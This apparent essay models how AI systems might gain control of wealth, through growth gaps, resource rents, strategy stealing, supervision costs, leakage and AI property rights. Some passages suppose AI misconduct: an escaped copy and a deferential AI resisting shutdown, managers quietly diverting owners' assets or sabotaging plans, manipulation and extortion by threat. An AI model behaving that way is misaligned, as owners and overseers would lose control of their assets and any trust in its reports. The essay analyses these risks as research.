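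He concedes that people may never find a machine-made substitute for watching the best human athletes. In that case, most of the wages might go to a few stars, and the typical worker would gain little.

The division of wealth between humans and AI systems depends on who buys human services as well as on the price. If AI systems do not care for concerts, they will not pay human musicians. But when one person pays another, total human wealth does not fall. If humans earn 10% on their wealth and consume machine-made goods worth 2% of it each year, their wealth grows by 8%, however much they also pay one another for songs and haircuts. If they shifted half of their machine-made consumption to human services, it would grow by 9%. A taste for human work could therefore narrow the growth gap even if no AI system shared it.

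### Land and natural resources

Owners can't accumulate land the way they accumulate machines. Trammell and Patel put the natural resource share, the part of world income paid for the use of land, minerals and other natural resources, at around 5%. If that share held and humans kept ownership of all natural resources, they would still receive about 5% of world income even if AI systems owned every machine and no human earned a wage. In an economy a hundred times the size of today's, that would be about five times present world income.

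This floor does not depend on saving. If the economy grows by 8% a year and resources keep earning 5% of total income, rents also grow by 8% a year, so a landowner can spend all her rent without falling behind. The owner of a machine that earns 10% a year would have to reinvest four fifths of her income to keep up.

Human landowners' share of wealth could be larger than their share of income, because the price of land reflects expected growth in rents. Suppose total income is 100, of which machines earn 95 and land earns 5, and investors require a 10% return. The machines are worth 95/0.10, or 950. If rents are expected to grow by 8% a year, the land is worth 5/(0.10 − 0.08), or 250, which is 21% of all wealth. If rents are expected to grow by only 3% a year, the land is worth 71, which is 7% of all wealth.

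The resource share might also rise. Once machines replace workers, land and energy could play labour's former role. If land took the place of workers in the first economy above, quadrupling the machines would raise the landowners' share of income from 50% to 80% and cut the machines' return from 50% to 8%. Trammell and Patel presume that natural resources would earn about 100% of income if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. If humans still owned the resources, AI systems that owned nearly all the machines would then receive almost none of the income.

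Resource scarcity could be a long way off. The resource share was much higher in the distant past, and Trammell and Patel see few signs of a rebound. Farmers have found ways to grow more food on less land, and Trammell notes that mining accounts for only 1.2% of American output. Cheap machine labour might keep opening up new sources of energy and materials, which would postpone scarcity.

The rents would also be very unequally distributed. Trammell and Patel point out that the value of a typical house comes mostly from the building and its neighbours, and that the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. Humans also hold title to little beyond the Earth's land. If AI systems claimed resources in space that eventually earned 90% of all resource income, the human floor would drop from 5%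 of world income to 0.5%.

The floor protects humans only while they own the resources. Selling land is harmless if the sellers invest the proceeds as well as the buyers would have, but if they spend the money, they lose the rents permanently. For AI systems to end up with nearly all wealth, they must acquire the resources as well as the machines.

### Physical limits

Exponential growth in the number of machines or in their energy use can't continue forever. Sunlight brings the Earth roughly 9,000 times as much energy as people now use. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would reach that amount in about 300 years, and at 30% a year in about 30. Capturing the Sun's entire output would allow about 1,000 years of growth at 3%, or 100 years at 30%. Expanding to other stars would not remove the limit, because nothing travels faster than light. The volume of space within reach therefore grows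 at most with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually overtakes that.

The value of output could grow for longer than energy use, because people or machines might keep inventing better uses for the same energy. Trammell thinks this could continue for an extremely long time. But a population of robots that doubled every year would soon run out of energy, however valuable their output was.

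How far AI systems' share of wealth can rise before growth ends depends on the kind of advantage they have. If their wealth grows five percentage points a year faster than human wealth, their share rises further when overall growth is slow, because growth then lasts longer. Starting with 1% of all wealth, they would own more than half well before the end of 300 years of 3% growth, but only about 4% after 30 years of 30% growth.

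If AI wealth instead always grows a tenth faster than human wealth, the AI share depends on how much human wealth has grown, not how fast. A 9,000-fold increase in human wealth then multiplies the ratio of AI to human wealth by 9,000^0.1, or about 2.5, which raises a 1% share to 2.5%. A 20-trillion-fold increase, roughly the ratio of the Sun's output to present energy use, would raise the 1% share to 18%. For the AI share to reach half, human wealth would have to grow by a factor of 99^10, or about 10^20.

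Once growth ends, people also need to save less to keep their share of wealth. With 8% growth and a 10% return, owners of machines can spend only a fifth of their income without falling behind. When total wealth has stopped growing, they can spend everything left after replacing worn-out machines, and AI systems can gain only what humans sell, give away or lose. AI systems that still tried to save would have nothing new to buy, so they would bid up the price of human-owned assets until some owners sold.

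## Whether humans can copy what AI investors do

People can use AI systems to invest too. If an unaligned AI (one that pursues goals that the people it acts for do not share) finds a way to earn 12% a year, a human with an equally capable system can presumably earn the same. Any growth gap that came from skill would then close. This is the strongest objection to the claim that the gap would last, and it can also be stated mathematically.

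Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* analyzes games in which each player chooses an action and the rules then divide a fixed total among the players. The rules are symmetric, so each player's share depends on what the players do and not on who they are. Suppose there are 100 players of equal size, one unaligned AI and 99 human groups, and the humans know how the AI chooses its action. If each human group chooses the same way the AI does, independently of the others, nothing distinguishes the 100 players. Each then expects a hundredth of the total, and the humans together expect 99%.

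In general, a coalition with at least k/(k + 1) of the players, where k is a whole number, can secure at least that fraction of the total on average. A coalition with 99% of the players is therefore guaranteed 99% of the total (k = 99), but one with 60% is guaranteed only half (k = 1). For example, suppose five players each pick red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays one unit to everyone in the smaller. Two allies who pick different colours always make a combined gain, so the other three make a combined loss despite being the majority.

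A coalition with less than half of the players has no guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, players name a number from an enormous list, and those who named the most popular number share the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number takes nearly everything. The theorem's guarantee therefore applies to humans only while they hold most of the resources, and then passes to the AI systems.

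The guarantee also holds only on average. If the rules gave everything to one of the 100 players, humans' expected share would still be 99%, but they would have a 1% chance of ending up with nothing.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Markets and politics are not symmetric games with known strategies, so Christiano needed a further assumption to apply Taylor's result to them. His strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain the group a similar amount of flexible influence.

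Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. Humans need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wanted only paperclips could put its resources straight into paperclip factories, and humans would gain nothing by copying that. But it would first have to acquire resources such as money, land or computing power, which are useful for almost any purpose. Christiano thinks strategies for acquiring resources are the easiest to copy. An aligned AI, which does what its owner wants, can make the same investments and put the money into its owner's bank account.

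The term "strategy stealing" comes from game theory and doesn't imply theft. Christiano explained in the discussion below his post that the human's AI would use the same procedure its rival had used to find a strategy, rather than copy the rival's trades afterward. An investor who waited for a rival to buy a share before buying it herself would pay a higher price. Keeping its trades secret would give an AI no advantage as long as humans had an equally good way of finding trades.

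*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of a hedge fund with $1 million that mistakenly hands $100,000 to a competitor. The fund can protect the rest by splitting it into nine funds of $100,000 that invest as the competitor does, and so expect to keep 90% of the combined wealth. This can go wrong if the fund doesn't understand the competitor's strategy, or if it can't carry the strategy out, for instance because it has no machine-learning engineers. Enough detail about the strategy can make up for a lack of skill. For example, a fund that had the competitor's source code and data could run the same program without those engineers.

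If even a minority of human owners copied AI investors well enough for their wealth to grow as fast as the AI's, that would cap the AI share, as the patient humans did in the earlier example. Everyone else's share of total wealth could still shrink to almost nothing.

### Losses that happen once and losses that recur

Christiano's post lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He concludes that it isn't really true but is close enough to be useful. A failure matters most to the argument about wealth if it recurs. If a disaster destroyed half of human wealth once, an AI share of 1% would rise to about 2% and stay there. If humans lost 1% of their wealth every year and AI systems lost nothing, the AI share would reach half in about 460 years and keep rising.

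He considers failure to align AI the most important item on the list. If every highly intelligent AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. Humans would have to invest without the best AI, and they would earn less every year for as long as the problem lasted. If the problem were solved late, they would suffer a one-time loss instead. For example, a five-point gap that lasted 20 years would raise the AI share from 1% to 2.7%, and the share would then stay at that level.

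Alignment might also be possible but expensive. Researchers call the extra cost an alignment tax. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) imagines that a company spends a trillion dollars to build an AI system and a copy of the system escapes. The copy avoids the alignment tax, but the company starts with between 100 and a million times as many resources, so the tax would have to be very large for the copy to catch up.

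They compare the copy to a rogue employee with $100 million who competes with her former employer, a trillion-dollar hedge fund. They write that she catches up in 13 years if her growth rate is twice as high, but this is correct only if her wealth doubles relative to the fund's every year. A commenter called Hoagy calculated that catching up would take 189 years if the fund earned 5% a year and she earned 10%. Exact compounding gives 198 years.

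The main point of Xu and Shulman's essay is that her $100 million understates her stake, because she also knows the fund's trading strategies. Her real stake may be closer to 10% of the fund's value than to 0.01%. Similarly, an escaped AI is itself the company's most valuable intellectual property. Knowing the strategies reduces the fund's head start but doesn't change the growth gap, because the fund still knows them too. The smaller head start considerably shortens the time needed to catch up. If the fund earns 5% a year and a rival earns 10%, a rival who starts with a tenth of the fund's wealth catches up in about 50 years.

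Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that perhaps no amount of spending on the alignment tax would make the copy still inside the company work fully for its owner, since the copy could refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company's plans. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, questioned the idea of a race between two stocks of resources, since an AI could steal or sabotage the company's assets without outgrowing it.

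### What supervision costs

Suppose humans can align their AI managers, but only by paying 0.5% of their wealth each year to supervise them. The money might pay for human auditors, other AI systems that check the managers' work, or tests of each new version before it takes over. An unaligned AI manages its own money, so it doesn't have this cost. The humans and the unaligned AI both earn 10% a year before the cost of supervision and reinvest everything that remains.

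The gap is half a percentage point a year. If AI systems start with 1% of all wealth, they have 1.3% after 50 years and 1.6% after a century. They reach 10% after 480 years and half after 919. A cost of this size would matter very little to anyone now alive, though it would eventually leave humans with almost nothing.

The result changes completely if the cost grows more slowly than wealth. For example, the same set of safety tests might be enough for a million dollars or a billion. The table assumes that humans start with 99 units, so supervision costs them about half a unit in the first year.

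| How the cost of supervision changes | AI share after a century | AI share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% of wealth | 1.6% | Approaches 100%, passing half in year 919 |
| Halves every 20 years as a fraction of wealth, but never falls below 0.05% | 1.2% | Approaches 100%, passing half after about 9,000 years |
| Doubles each time wealth quadruples | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Stays at about half a unit a year | 1.05% | 1.05% |

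In the last two rows, the cost shrinks towards zero as a fraction of wealth, so humans suffer only a one-time loss. If the cost is fixed, about five units of their capital pay for supervision forever, and the other 94 grow as fast as the AI's one unit.

These savings depend on scale, as the costs of managing money generally do, so small owners would have to invest through a shared, supervised fund to get them.

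The cost might instead rise as AI managers became more capable and harder to check. Supervision can also reduce returns without a fee, for example if humans allow only investments they understand. If fees and forgone returns together came to five points a year, AI systems would go from 1% of wealth to half in 92 years. The cost would also reach five points if supervision always took a twentieth of the return and returns rose from 10% to 100% a year.

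Unaligned AI systems might have costs of their own, such as checking that their copies stay loyal or hiding from the authorities, so only the difference between their costs and humans' costs affects the growth gap. If an AI system spent 0.3% of its wealth a year on these costs while humans spent 0.5%, it would need about 2,300 years to go from 1% of all wealth to half. Supervision is worth paying for if unsupervised managers would divert more money each year than the supervision costs.

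### Advantages that humans may be unable or unwilling to copy

Even with well-aligned AI systems, people still have bodies to protect. Christiano notes that an AI indifferent to human life could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. Machines could be vulnerable too, because they depend on complicated infrastructure.

Protection against such threats, like supervision, would cause only a one-time loss if its cost were fixed. But if shelters and medical defences always took the same fraction of human wealth, perhaps because richer people had more to defend, they would create a lasting growth gap.

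Manipulation is a form of attack that requires fewer resources. If an aligned AI takes its goals from whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect the AI by changing the owner's mind. People could defend themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but Christiano doubts they would accept this, because giving up contact with other people would be a much greater sacrifice than physically isolating themselves from a danger. Some values may also be easier to spread than others. If a simple ideology spreads more easily than a subtle one, people who hold the subtle one could not copy its success.

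If a rival tricked the owners of a tenth of human wealth once, and everyone else was then on guard, the loss would not recur. But each generation of owners is new to the trick. If a rival persuaded the owners of a constant fraction of human wealth every year, the losses would compound like any other growth gap.

Recklessness can raise growth directly. Some AI investors might not mind risking the destruction of the world, so they could use productive technologies that humans would avoid. This growth advantage would persist, but the world may not survive long enough for it to matter. Suppose an AI gains an extra percentage point of growth a year by running a 1% yearly risk of a catastrophe that destroys everyone's wealth. Its share of wealth would take 460 years to grow from 1% to half, and the chance that the world survives that long is about 1%. Christiano does not think recklessness is a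 big problem, mainly because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident.

A willingness to destroy the world is more useful as a threat. In Christiano's example, agents with 1% of the influence threaten to destroy everything unless they receive half. The other 99% can't make the same threat, because they want the world to survive. If the majority gave in, the minority would gain as much in a day as it would in 92 years from a five-point growth gap. The majority would suffer this loss only once, unless the threat could be repeated. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the total in her games is fixed and no player can destroy it.

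AI systems may also find it easier to cooperate. If their goals are simple enough to write down, several systems could combine those goals into an explicit compromise and act as one. People who want to keep their options open can't write their goals down this way, so they need contracts, boards and courts to govern what they own together. Christiano thinks existing ways of sharing control are good enough to prevent a big problem, and he points out that the advantage from easier cooperation can't exceed what a large coalition gains in efficiency.

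Even with that limit, a coalition's share of wealth could keep growing, because a one-time improvement in profitability can create a permanent gap in growth rates. A coalition that became 20% more profitable, and never improved again, would earn 7.2% a year where humans earned 6%. If both sides reinvested everything, it would go from 1% of all wealth to half in about 380 years. A one-off saving, such as the cost of a lawsuit that the coalition avoided, would shift the shares only once.

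Scruples have a similar effect. If some profitable investments require fraud or cruelty and humans refuse to make them, only AI systems without such scruples will profit from them. As in the earlier example of AI systems that always got the best projects, the growth gap would shrink as their wealth grew but never close, as long as dishonest projects remained a fixed fraction of the economy and nobody punished the dishonesty. Wei Dai suggested that an AI might even choose methods that cause great suffering so that humans would be unwilling to copy them. Christiano replied that he was unsure whether this was possible.

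### An obedient AI and its owner's mistakes

Dai's objection that a deferential AI carries out its owner's mistakes applies to investing as well as to saving. The owner would lose more from these mistakes if there were unaligned AI systems around to exploit them. One likely mistake is failing to see the point of a subtle strategy, in which case the owner's AI will not use it.

Christiano's answer is that a person would ask her AI only for flexible influence, so she would not have to choose the strategy. The AI would interpret her request as she would after reflection. If she thought that rivals were gathering more useful resources than her AI was, the AI would serve her better by gathering those too.

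Dai replied with an analogy to chess. A player facing a superhuman opponent may know that the opponent is taking the better positions, but she can't do anything about it unless she hands over every move to an AI that simply plays to win. He also accused Christiano of being vague about what the user wants. Dai wrote that Christiano's AI seemed to follow very narrow wishes, such as scheduling an appointment, when Christiano argued that it would be safe, but had a task as broad as acquiring influence when he argued that it could compete.

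Under the broad version, an AI follows what its owner would want after reflection. It might decide, perhaps wrongly, that she would want it to keep running, and so resist when she tries to turn it off. Christiano accepted that people may want to ensure that they can always correct an AI, even when they would not choose this on reflection.

Owners therefore face the same trade-off between growth and control as people who set up trusts they cannot break. If a woman's interventions lower her investment return by half a percentage point a year, she falls behind at the same rate as an owner who pays 0.5% a year for supervision.

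Dai's objection is weaker for ordinary investing than for chess. A person doesn't need to understand a trade to see whether their balance has risen, and they can compare it with other people's. They would have more trouble judging assets whose value shows only much later, such as a reputation or a technology that takes decades to develop. A deferential AI that neglected these assets might match its rivals' returns for years before falling behind.

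### Values that favour expansion

Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* considers the case in which alignment works. AI systems do all the work, human values direct it, and it no longer matters that people can't compete as workers. He worries that different values might then compete with each other, and that good ones might lose.

He distinguishes this from an ordinary arms race, in which both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons and would gain from an agreement they could trust. Two owners who waste resources racing to settle new galaxies would also gain from such an agreement, even if one of them wants only paperclips. But an owner with the "locust-like" values described earlier might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and it would refuse an agreement to slow down because it doesn't want the galaxy for anything else. A human-directed AI could copy this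 strategy only by burning most of the resources it was competing for.

Whether burning resources to expand faster would help much depends on physics. A ship at 99% of the speed of light takes about 1.01 million years to travel a million light years. At 99.9% it arrives less than 1% sooner and needs about 3.5 times as much energy. A lead that small would be decisive only if the first to arrive could hold the whole galaxy, or if attackers in space had the advantage over defenders. Carlsmith does not claim to know whether it would be. If expansion did favour owners who burned resources, their share would grow faster while unclaimed resources remained. After that, they could gain only by taking what others owned.

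A milder conflict could arise on Earth. Suppose human owners always keep a tenth of their wealth as forests and historic cities that earn nothing, while the rest earns 10% a year. The wealth of an AI system that invests everything productively would grow one percentage point faster each year, rising from 1% of all wealth to half in 460 years. If humans protected only the forests and cities that exist today and never added to them, the loss would happen only once.

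Carlsmith admits that he chose the competitor to suit his argument. Humans need to match only the rivals that actually appear, and perhaps nobody will ever build an AI with purely expansionist values. But he sees gradual pressure toward such values, because any owner who starts to value power for its own sake gains a slight edge over those who value it only for what it can do.

If the pressure is real, copying would not be enough, and humans would have to prevent such owners from arising or limit their growth by law or force. Carlsmith finds this frightening too, since a government with enough control to do it could become tyrannical or end all growth and discovery. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this control.

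## How wealth comes to be owned or controlled by AI

If AI systems never acquired capital of their own, they would have no wealth to compound, so their share would stay at zero and humans would have no rival owners to restrain. Humans ultimately own almost all assets today, often through a company, a fund or a state. AI systems would gain control of capital only if people gave it to them, lost it to them in a bargain or a fraud, or stopped checking what they did with it.

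### Degrees of control

An AI system can have four kinds of say over an asset.

| Role of the AI system | Who can overrule it | Is the asset AI-controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| It advises, and a person decides | The owner, before each decision | No |
| It manages the asset under a mandate that the owner can revoke | The owner, by taking the money back | No, apart from anything it diverts |
| It decides in practice, because nobody can check it | Nobody, short of a court or a government | Yes, if it pursues its own ends |
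| It holds legal title | Courts and governments | Yes, unless it holds the asset for somebody else |

Legal title therefore doesn't settle who controls an asset. The roles also overlap, since an adviser whose client approves everything has a manager's power. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the owner could find out that the system was using the asset for its own ends, and whether she could then take it back without destroying its value. For Luna, the shopkeeping agent, the answer to both questions is yes, because Andon Labs could inspect its work and close the shop.

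When an AI system runs an index fund, the money fairly clearly stays under human control, even though nobody approves each trade. The system's only task is to hold every company in proportion to its value, and investors can compare the fund's return with the published index and sell if the two differ. It is less clear who controls the votes that come with the shares. A large fund votes on directors and mergers at thousands of companies, and few investors look up how it voted. An AI system that cast those votes for its own purposes would gain influence over the companies while investors still received the index return.

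A family trust with an AI trustee is closer to the boundary between human and AI control. Beneficiaries often can't dismiss a trustee just because they dislike its decisions, and the founder who wrote its instructions may be dead. The trustee has little discretion if it's told to buy government bonds and pay each grandchild $50,000 a year, but a great deal if it's told to serve the family's long-run interest. If it took the latter as a reason to reinvest everything forever, and also bought computing power for itself, it would control the trust's wealth even though all the beneficiaries were human.

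A company that AI systems run for human shareholders could count as controlled by humans or by AI. If it earns 10% a year on its capital, the AI managers might pay shareholders 9% and spend 1% on their own projects. If the shareholders could sell and recover their capital, it is still theirs, and AI systems gain the equivalent of 1% of it a year. If they couldn't, and the managers could stop the dividends at will, AI systems control the whole company and the dividends are in effect gifts.

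### What the law allows

Longreads' *to whom does the world belong* (2024), an essay on who should own what AI systems create, notes that current AI systems cannot own property and that most jurisdictions reserve intellectual property for humans. A trustee is the legal owner of a trust's assets, so an AI system that cannot own property cannot formally be a trustee. A human trustee could still do whatever an AI system recommended.

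Several American states have explicitly denied AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The article lists Tennessee's bill as pending in June, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor had already signed it. None of these laws and bills has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review. A court challenge to Utah's law is pending. AI was often not the main target of these measures. Idaho's law, for example, also denies personhood to animals and elements of the environment, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*.

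The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would stop AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, and would attribute assets that an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for the system. It would also bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers. Didonna (2026) reports in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* that Missouri's Senate Bill 859 has similar provisions.

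Such rules would give people a legal claim to recover what an AI system had accumulated, but they would do much less about practical control. Delaware already requires company directors to be natural persons, but a natural person can sign whatever the software proposes. Wyoming and Tennessee, by contrast, recognise organisations that members govern "through a consensus algorithm". The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that autonomous code could control an ordinary legal entity through private agreements. An AI system that needed a legal owner for its assets might therefore obtain a company more easily than legal personhood.

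### Companies for AI systems to run

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose to regulate this arrangement through a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". They start from the problem that an AI agent can copy itself, hire other agents and vanish, so the victim of a harmful act may never learn which system acted or for whom.

AI systems would run each A-corp, but identifiable humans would own it, and a public register would record their names. The company could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI system would need a secure digital key to act on the company's behalf. Whoever held the main key could issue narrower permissions, such as one that let a single copy of the system spend up to $100. Investigators could then trace a payment through the chain of permissions to the company and its human owners.

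Arbel and colleagues expect competition to give these companies stable goals. AI systems need money and computing power to achieve anything, so the AI managers would guard their company's assets and share control only with systems that had the same aims. Companies that did this badly would run out of money. In the long run, a surviving company's goals would generally match those of its senior AI managers. Those managers would then respond to fines, because fines would leave them less money to pursue their goals. But assets that serve AI managers' goals also fit the definition of AI-controlled capital, even if the company's registered shareholder is human.

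The human owner would have some defence. Arbel and colleagues suggest that if the managers' aims diverged from hers, she might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. If the company was doing well, she might prefer to pay the AI managers a salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own ends. These defences work only if she notices the divergence before the managers spend the money.

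They answer the worry that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by arguing that the gains from automation might otherwise go to the few companies that develop the technology, whereas governments could tax A-corps and voters could restrict them. That comparison isn't relevant to how AI comes to own or control wealth, because the developers' gains would go to human shareholders.

### Property rights for AI systems

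In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) would let AI systems themselves own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Their proposal concerns systems that coherently pursue their own goals, which overlap only partly with what humans want, as Salib explained in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). The law currently treats such systems as property. Salib and Goldstein argue that this traps humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by disempowering the other even though both would prefer peace to conflict.

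An example with invented numbers shows how property and contract rights might help prevent conflict. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and nothing to the victim, and open war is worth 1 to each. Each side then does better by attacking, whether the other attacks (1 instead of 0) or stays peaceful (4 instead of 3). Now suppose the rights let the two sides trade, which raises the value of peace to 5 for each. Neither side then gains by attacking a peaceful partner, since a surprise attack is still worth only 4. Each would still attack if it expected to be attacked, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

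Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, notes that this proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour. His own argument, which is meant to hold even once human labour becomes worthless, is that AI systems that owned property would have a reason to preserve the legal order that protected it. Even a system that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips, which would be safer than revolting. The argument requires many AI systems that develop gradually alongside people. A single system that quickly surpassed everyone would have nobody to trade with or fear, though Assadi puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at only 5 to 10%.

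He also expects AI rights to give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. A company now keeps whatever its AI systems earn. If the systems had a right to their wages, a company that spent $1 million training a system that went on to earn $2 million would break even only if the system chose to hand over half. Developers would therefore try to build systems that wanted to repay them. But this is a narrow kind of alignment, because a system could be generous to its developer while caring little about anyone else.

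Mowshowitz's objection, that AI systems would end up with all the capital if the law let them own it, applies here even if everyone continues to respect human property. Rights would give AI systems the initial wealth that compounding requires, and wages would keep adding to it. Suppose humans own 100 units of wealth and AI workers earn 10 units a year. If the AI workers hand over nine tenths of their earnings, they still keep 1 unit in the first year, equal to 1% of what humans owned at the start. Assadi doesn't estimate how large the AI share would become.

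This objection matters more if AI systems would own nothing without rights, because granting rights would then start the compounding. It matters less if they would acquire capital anyway, through front companies or owners who had stopped paying attention, since rights would then mainly make that wealth visible and subject to the courts.

### Why owning everything at the start may not be enough

Millidge argues that people who owned all the capital at the start of the transition would still lose most of their share. Besides the leak of 1% a round described earlier, he gives several reasons why landed aristocracies lost their dominance.

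Before the Industrial Revolution, capital was mostly farmland, which had a fairly predictable yield. Factories, canals and railways later earned far more, though less reliably, and experience of collecting farm rents was little help in judging them. After an AI transition, the most valuable assets might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has yet invented. Owners of today's assets could sell them and buy the new ones, but only if they recognised the new ones in time.

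Investors who bought a share of every business wouldn't have to choose among them, but most savers can't buy shares in young private firms directly. If they invest in these firms at all, it is through a pension fund that invests in a venture fund, both of which charge fees. Many fast-growing businesses also need little outside money. Early industrialists often borrowed enough for a single factory or mine and used its profits to build the next, so outsiders had little chance to invest.

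People who supply capital also struggle to charge what it is worth to the user. Suppose a field earns £10 a year as farmland but £100 as the site of a mill. Only the mill owner knows what the mill will earn, and other landlords offer similar fields for little more than £10, so he pays about that much in rent and keeps about £90. A landlord who knew what the mill would earn and had no competitors could charge nearly £100. In Millidge's account, AI agents would take the mill owner's place. They would understand the new businesses better than human investors did, and would build up their own capital from the difference between what the investors' capital earned and what they paid for it.

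He adds that shareholders already have limited control over managers, so people might lose practical control of AI-run companies long before they lose ownership. Even so, he expects the transition to take many decades or centuries.

Europe's aristocrats could have lost a large part of their share of the economy even if, as critics object, their heirs are still very rich on average. A fortune that grew by 1% a year for two centuries, in an economy that grew by 2%, would become seven times as large, but its share of the economy would fall by 86%. Today's titled families are also a poor sample, because families that lost their land no longer attract notice. Britain's are especially unrepresentative because England had only 168 peers in 1707, whereas 7 or 8% of Spaniards counted as nobles in 1768. Neither Millidge nor his critics give figures for what became of the typical landed family, so the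 history supports his case only loosely.

A stronger objection to the analogy is that aristocrats did not own the industrialists. The mill owner in the example keeps his £90 only because nobody owns him. If the families with a given percentage of the land had also commanded the same percentage of all industrialists and workers, all devoted to making those families richer, the profits from new mills would have gone to the old families. Humans with reliably aligned AI systems would be in that position. Trammell and Patel similarly expect new fortunes to stop displacing old ones when entrepreneurs are capital that their owners can bequeath.

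Millidge's argument is therefore much stronger for AI agents that keep what they earn than for agents that work faithfully for an owner. This fits his remedy, which is to prevent AI systems from copying themselves, trading and covering their own costs independently of people. He sees little commercial reason to build systems that can do this. That seems optimistic, since an agent that can pursue a goal for years without supervision would be worth more to an employer than one that can't.

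Kulveit is more pessimistic. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he mocks people who first tell themselves that their labour will always be valuable and, when they give that up, that their shares in AI companies will be, because private property will always remain "sacred and human". He expects humans to lose control of the state along with their share of capital, whereas Millidge thinks political power would last longer than economic power. These remarks describe a sequence of events but not how fast capital would change hands.

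### Adding leakage to the model

Leakage, written λ, is the fraction of human-controlled wealth that passes into AI control each year. Let g now be the growth gap that saving and returns would produce without it. In a short period dt, humans lose λH dt and AI systems gain the same amount, where H is human wealth. Adding this transfer to the share equation gives

ds/dt = (1 − s)(g × s + λ)

This reduces to the earlier equation when λ is zero. With any leakage, the AI share s can start at zero and still rise. If there is no growth gap, the human share shrinks at the rate λ, so leakage of 1% a year halves it in ln(2)/0.01, or about 69 years. The AI workers who kept a tenth of their wages would therefore hold half of all wealth after about 69 years if they kept gaining 1% of human wealth a year, even if they saved and invested no better than people.

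The table shows how many years AI systems would take to go from nothing to half of all wealth.

| Leakage a year | No growth gap | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 46 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 147 | 77 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 264 | 124 |

Without a growth gap, a tenfold cut in leakage makes the shift take ten times as long. With a gap of two percentage points, the same cut adds only about a century, because even a small leak provides capital that then compounds. Reducing leakage therefore protects people much better if they can also match AI owners' growth.

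AI systems do not end up with all wealth if their wealth grows more slowly than human wealth or if some of it flows back to humans. Suppose 1% of human wealth leaks to AI systems each year. If AI systems spend so much that their wealth grows four points a year more slowly, their share levels off at 25%. If there is no growth gap but they pass 4% of their wealth back to humans each year, perhaps as rent or taxes, their share levels off at 20%.

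### How much an agent can take

Economists have studied leakage between humans for decades as agency costs. An agent who knows more than the person she works for can often get more from a job than the minimum she would have accepted to do it. The excess is called an agency rent. For example, a mechanic can earn one by recommending an unnecessary repair. Agency rents tend to be larger when the task is complex and the results are hard to judge, and smaller when several agents compete for the work. An AI agent might take its rent as computing power instead of money.

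Hanson has argued that this research counts against Christiano's warnings about AI, which Hanson took to imply enormous agency rents. Christiano replied that ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively rich, and that people could become richer too while losing influence over the future. The leakage equation supports Christiano. Equity mutual funds charged 1% of assets a year in 2007, which was not widely seen as catastrophic, but if AI managers took that much from their clients, the human share would halve within a lifetime.

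Most such fees now go to firms that humans own, so they are not leakage. A rough estimate of λ is the product of three numbers: the fraction of human wealth that AI systems manage, the fraction of those systems (by assets managed) that divert money to their own ends, and the fraction of their managed assets that they divert each year. If AI systems managed half of human wealth, and a tenth of them diverted 1% a year, λ would be 0.05%. AI's share of all wealth would then take almost 1,400 years to grow from zero to half without a growth gap, and about 180 years with a gap of two percentage points.

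An owner who looked only at returns would need about a century to detect a loss of one percentage point a year, if luck affected returns as much as in the earlier example of an AI fund. Comparing many similar funds would be quicker, and an audit might be faster still, unless the manager also kept the accounts.

Competition could push AI managers' rents far below what human managers earn. Copies of an AI system are cheap to run, so an owner could invite many of them to bid for the job and choose the lowest bid. This works better if the bidders have different goals. Copies of one model that shared a goal would have no reason to undercut each other, because the goal would benefit equally whichever copy won.

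An agent must also be able to keep the wealth it takes. If its operator switches it off after each task, and it has no memory and no account to leave money in, it can't accumulate wealth, though it can still waste its owner's. A legal right to hold property, a human accomplice, or a successor with the same goal would remove that obstacle.

Agency research can't set an upper limit on leakage. Most of its models assume that courts enforce contracts and that the owner knows every action available to the agent, even if she can't see which one it takes. Very few describe an agent who is cleverer than the owner. If a model allowed an AI manager to do something its owner had never imagined, the size of her loss would depend almost entirely on what the economist assumed the manager could do.

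## How long property rights last

If AI systems start with 1% of all wealth and their wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than that of humans, they will take 460 years to reach half. Throughout that time, somebody has to enforce their claims, or the claims of whoever owns the assets on paper. Property rights are necessary to the argument only because humans could otherwise stop the compounding by confiscating AI-controlled wealth. If AI systems seized human wealth or stopped honouring human claims, their share would rise even without a growth gap.

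### A yearly chance of confiscation

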